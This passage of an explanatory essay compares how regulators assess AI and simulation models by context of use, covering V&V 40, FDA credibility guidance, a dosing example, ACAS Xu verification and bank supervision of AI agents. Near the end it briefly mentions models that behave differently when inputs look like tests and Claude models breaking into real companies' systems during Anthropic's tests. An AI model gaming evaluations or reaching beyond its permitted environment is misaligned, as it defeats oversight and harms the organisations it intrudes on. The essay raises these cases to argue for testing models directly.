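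The OECD's and the Commission's explanations differ more than the definitions they explain. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a summary of the memorandum, says there is "no clear red line but a continuum" between AI and other software. On this account, people can develop the models inside an AI system by hand, as with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules, but its good moves came largely from reasoning about how a game might continue. The Commission, by contrast, excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with handwritten formulas, which is a fair description of Deep Blue. Yet it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI.

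Under the OECD's definition, a physics simulation might well count as AI, because it predicts the future from rules that people supplied. The OECD can accept such a broad definition because it doesn't impose fines and expects governments to add criteria when they use the definition for a particular purpose.

The OECD also says that the meaning of AI changes over time. Software that reads printed text uses textbook AI methods, but most people stopped calling it AI once it became ordinary. The Commission treats long use as a sign of basic data processing, which makes this habit close to a legal test. The OECD says a simple system can still be risky, though its safety may be easier to show. For example, an engineer could check a one-line rule for the dam's gates in a few minutes, but a mistake in it could still flood the town.

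## Regulation by what depends on the output

A regulator who cared only about the town below the dam could ask what decision depends on the forecast and how bad a mistake would be, without settling whether the forecast counts as AI. The operator's duties would then depend on things like whether an engineer has to confirm each opening of the gates, whereas under the AI Act they depend partly on which part of the system is learned. Engineers have had a written procedure of this kind since 2018. American regulators have applied versions of it to simulations and learned models, and bank supervisors now use similar ideas for AI agents.

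### The steps of V&V 40

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the procedure, called V&V 40, for simulations of medical devices. V&V stands for verification and validation, which Coveney and Highfield sum up as "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". They add a third task, uncertainty quantification, or working out how far off the result could be.

In a 2024 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) webinar, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the steps using the example of a metal implant that might crack inside a patient. The first step is to state the question of interest, which has to be about the world, not the model. For the implant, the question could be whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected loads, which is better than "Is the device safe?" because that is too broad.

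The second step is to state the context of use: what the model computes, how people will use the result, and what other evidence they will consider. For the implant, engineers might combine simulated stresses with laboratory load tests on real implants.

The third step is to assess the model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. It is low if the laboratory tests are almost enough to answer the question and high if the simulation is the only evidence. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong answer could do. A cracked implant could kill someone, so the consequence is high even if nobody uses a simulation.

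The model risk then determines how much evidence the engineers need. V&V 40 lists factors that affect a model's credibility and describes several levels of rigor for each. One factor is the number of samples tested in the laboratory, which can be a single implant, several, or enough for a statistical comparison. A medium risk would usually justify the middle level.

Much of this depends on judgment. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, said in the webinar that V&V 40 has no formula for a model's overall credibility, so somebody has to argue that the evidence is enough. Companies are also the first to assess their own models, and they have an interest in rating a model's influence low. The FDA therefore encourages them to submit their plans for comment before carrying them out.

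### From implants to drug trials

The FDA built on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). V&V 40 is written mostly for models that engineers can check with controlled laboratory tests, but a program that simulates a particular patient's arteries may need clinical or animal data instead. The FDA therefore described eight categories of evidence, including tests of the code, comparisons with patients, and calibration (tuning a model to fit data). Calibration can support a model's credibility, but validation requires data not used to build the model.

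The 2023 guidance covers physics-based and other mechanistic models, which compute results from a description of how something works. It does not cover standalone machine learning. Pathmanathan acknowledged that there is no clear way to separate the two types. For hybrid models, the FDA applies the guidance to the mechanistic parts and recommends assessing the learned parts separately, as far as possible. That would be difficult for a program like NeuralGCM, whose network also corrects numerical errors in its equations. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the industry group AdvaMed told the FDA to consider models by their context rather than their type.

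The FDA moved in that direction with *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency took the draft's main concepts from V&V 40 and acknowledged that the standard was developed for physics-based models. The draft has seven steps, the first three of which are the same as in V&V 40. Companies then plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate.

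The draft has two made-up examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in the hospital for 24 hours. The company now wants to use an AI model to decide who can go home. The model alone would make the decision, and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and overall risk are all high.

In the second example, an AI system examines pictures of vials to check that each contains the right amount of a drug. The consequence of a mistake is again high, but workers also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the AI system's influence low and the overall risk medium. If the company stopped measuring the samples, the risk would rise even though the AI system was the same.

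A company whose evidence falls short can collect more of it, add other safeguards, or change the model. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence, or give up the planned use.

The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-2026. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. In January, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI in drug development.

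### Two ways to choose a dose

Suppose a hospital is choosing a patient's first dose of an antibiotic. If less than 5 milligrams per liter remains after 12 hours, the infection may survive, but too much of the drug can damage the kidneys.

One program uses a mechanistic model. It assumes that the drug spreads through 30 liters of fluid and that the body removes it at a continuous rate of 10% an hour. This is the cooling rule again, with the amount of drug in place of the temperature gap. The required dose is

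5 × 30 × e^(0.1 × 12) = 498 milligrams

The other program is a neural network trained on the records of 20,000 patients. It takes a patient's age, weight and laboratory results and proposes a dose.

The first three steps give the same result for both programs. The question of interest is how large this patient's first dose should be. The program's influence may be low if a pharmacist calculates the dose independently and can overrule the program, but it is high if the program controls a pump directly. The consequence of a badly wrong dose is high either way. By the FDA's reasoning, the risk is medium with the pharmacist's check and high with the pump.

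The two programs need different evidence. For the mechanistic model, engineers can check whether the computer solves the equation correctly before any patient receives treatment. The table shows the dose the model recommends under different conditions.

| Calculation | Dose (mg) |
|---|---|
| One-hour steps | 531 |
| Six-minute steps | 501 |
| Exact solution | 498 |
| Exact solution, if the body removes 8% an hour | 392 |
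| Exact solution, if the body removes 12% an hour | 633 |

With one-hour steps, the numerical error is 33 milligrams, and shorter steps nearly eliminate it. The last two rows show a much larger uncertainty: if the hospital knows the patient's removal rate only to within two percentage points, the right dose could be anywhere between 392 and 633 milligrams. An engineer who checked only the numerical error would be far too confident in the answer.

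A reviewer can also question the model's assumptions directly. For example, the body removes some drugs at a constant proportional rate only at low concentrations in the blood, because the enzymes that break them down can handle only so much at once. The reviewer can look for studies on whether this antibiotic is one of these drugs.

Engineers can check the network's code for errors, but they can't test its answers by shortening a time step, because it doesn't solve an equation for the drug. They rely much more on data, and first need to know where the data came from. If the "right answer" in each training record was the dose that a doctor chose, the network learned to imitate doctors, including their mistakes. If the records also contain later blood levels, it could have learned which doses worked.

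The hospital then has to test the network on patients whose records nobody used to train it or choose between versions. The FDA suggests using data from another clinical trial or health care system, since patients at the same hospital may be too similar to those in the training data. It also asks for confidence intervals. Even if none of 300 test patients would have received a dangerous overdose, the true rate could still be about 1%. When people make decisions with the network's help, the FDA wants companies to test them together, because a pharmacist may catch some of the network's errors or come to trust it too much.

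(The word "validation" causes some confusion here. Many machine-learning developers use it for the data they use to compare versions of a model during development. The FDA calls these tuning data and does not accept them as an independent test.)

Finally, the hospital has to keep checking the network after it goes into use. Suppose the network recommends overdoses for 30% of patients with kidney disease and 1% of other patients. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, it recommends overdoses for 1.6% of patients overall. If the hospital then opens a kidney ward and the share with kidney disease rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 6.8%, although the network hasn't changed. The FDA calls this kind of shift data drift and recommends monitoring in proportion to the model's risk.

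The mechanistic model needs some of this evidence too, since its 10% figure also came from patients. But its theory helps with an unusual patient. If someone's kidneys remove only 5% of the drug an hour, the equation gives a dose of 273 milligrams, which is believable if the removal rate is accurate and the equation holds for this drug. A network trained on few such patients might still recommend nearly 500 milligrams. So the distinction between simulations and learned models affects what evidence people should ask for, but not how much is at stake.

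Like computational reliabilism, this approach doesn't require anyone to follow every step of the computation, but it does require people to specify the use for which a model should be reliable.

### Proving something about a neural network

Held-out tests can check only a finite number of cases, but researchers can sometimes prove that a network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

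Its designers began with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move. A computer used this model to score five possible pieces of advice for a huge number of encounters: turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly right, or do nothing because the path is clear. The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores, and together these took up less than 3 megabytes. The networks are learned models trained on the output of a model that people wrote.

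In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested prototypes of these networks with a program that searches for violations of a stated rule. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit either outputs zero or passes on its weighted input. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to linear equations. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to do this, far too many to try individually, so the program rules out large groups of them at once. If it can show that no input in the range breaks the rule, the rule holds even for inputs that nobody has tested.

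Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never advise that the path was clear when another aircraft was between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying toward the drone. They also found a case that ordinary tests could easily have missed, in which one network broke a rule about when it could change its previous advice.

As with proofs in Lean, it matters exactly what the theorem states. These rules concern single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined what happens when an aircraft follows the networks' advice over time. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even with perfect sensors, instant responses and another aircraft that only flew straight.

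Formal proof is a powerful form of verification, but it doesn't replace validation. Even a perfect copy of the table would be only as good as the designers' model of how aircraft move. Formal proof also requires a precisely stated rule. "Don't advise that the path is clear when an aircraft is approaching head-on" can be written as inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "give good medical advice" that way.

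### Bank models and payment agents

In 2011, long before the FDA's draft, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued one set of guidance for both types of model. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The definition covered both a simulation of how a recession would affect a bank's loans and a neural network that predicts which borrowers will default.

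On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new definition, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats, is narrower because it applies only to "complex" methods and no longer mentions mathematical theories. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The recession simulation and the default network would normally still qualify. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* explains that scrutiny depends on a bank's exposure to a model and the model's purpose, which is roughly how V&V 40 uses influence and consequence.

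The April guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The agencies also said they would not criticize banks merely for failing to follow the guidance. An opinion piece in American Banker agreed that the old framework was a poor fit for language models but argued that removing it without a replacement was risky.

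The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with a framework for its bank examiners. It ranks uses in four tiers, from tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data to systems that act with considerable autonomy and could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), examiners should expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, not where the technology is more complex. (An executive order now has federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". The OCC uses the new name for the technologies it previously called AI, so the change of label says nothing about their risk.)

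The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports an OCC example in which a simple agent that follows written rules and can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft documents. The payment agent might not even count as a model under the April definition, since its rules don't have to be based on statistical or financial theory. A supervisor who looked only at programs that meet that definition could miss it, but would catch it by asking what each program can do with customers' money.

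The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. It shows how supervisors could apply this approach to agents, but there is no record yet of how well it works.

### General-purpose assistants

V&V 40 works well for an implant simulation because the simulation has one defined use. A general-purpose assistant may answer questions about drug doses, contracts and homework within the same minute. Its developer can't list every question of interest, let alone collect evidence for each. The assistant may also change before testing is finished. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognizes that testing a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run or its behavior changes with new prompts and updates. The evidence is even less reliable if a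 model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

Regulators can assess each use of an AI assistant separately, because the same assistant can be low risk in a bank's marketing department and high risk in payments. A bank that connects an assistant to its payment system decides which accounts the assistant can reach, how much it can transfer and who has to approve a payment. The National Law Review notes that the bank remains accountable even when the AI is part of another company's product.

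The bank can reduce the assistant's influence by having a person check its decisions, but only if that person can actually check them. A person who must approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. The OCC warns examiners about this sort of high-volume approval, and its framework refers to limits on how fast an agent can act and ways to shut it down.

Some uses are still too varied to assess one question at a time, such as a medical assistant that answers whatever a doctor asks. An August press release from the FDA (2026) describes a possible solution modeled loosely on how physicians qualify, since they are licensed without a list of every patient they will see. Developers would first test the assistant against benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical use and continue to monitor it afterward. The FDA has so far only asked for comments on the idea. The comparison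 with physicians is imperfect because a person who passes a difficult medical exam can usually be trusted with easier questions on the same subject, while a language model may answer the difficult ones and fail on an easy one. A competency test for a model would therefore have to be broader than one for a person.

The reply works best when an institution stands between the model and the decision, and less well when someone at home asks a public chatbot how much of a medicine to take. There, no hospital has defined the context of use, no pharmacist checks the answer, and the developer may not know that the person acted on it. The developer could still treat dosing questions as a foreseeable high-risk use and test them separately, but it can't do this for every question that might turn out to matter.

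Assessing each use also misses harm that has nothing to do with the planned use. The FDA's draft defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a bad decision, "and not risk intrinsic to the model". This is reasonable for a program that estimates doses, since the main harm it can do is to estimate them wrongly, but it isn't enough for an agent that can use a computer. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during Anthropic's tests, their planned use was an exercise on simulated computers, so an assessment of that use would probably have rated the consequences of a mistake as low. For such agents, regulators need tests of the model itself as well as each of its uses, to find out what it can do if its instructions, permissions or surroundings are not what people intended.
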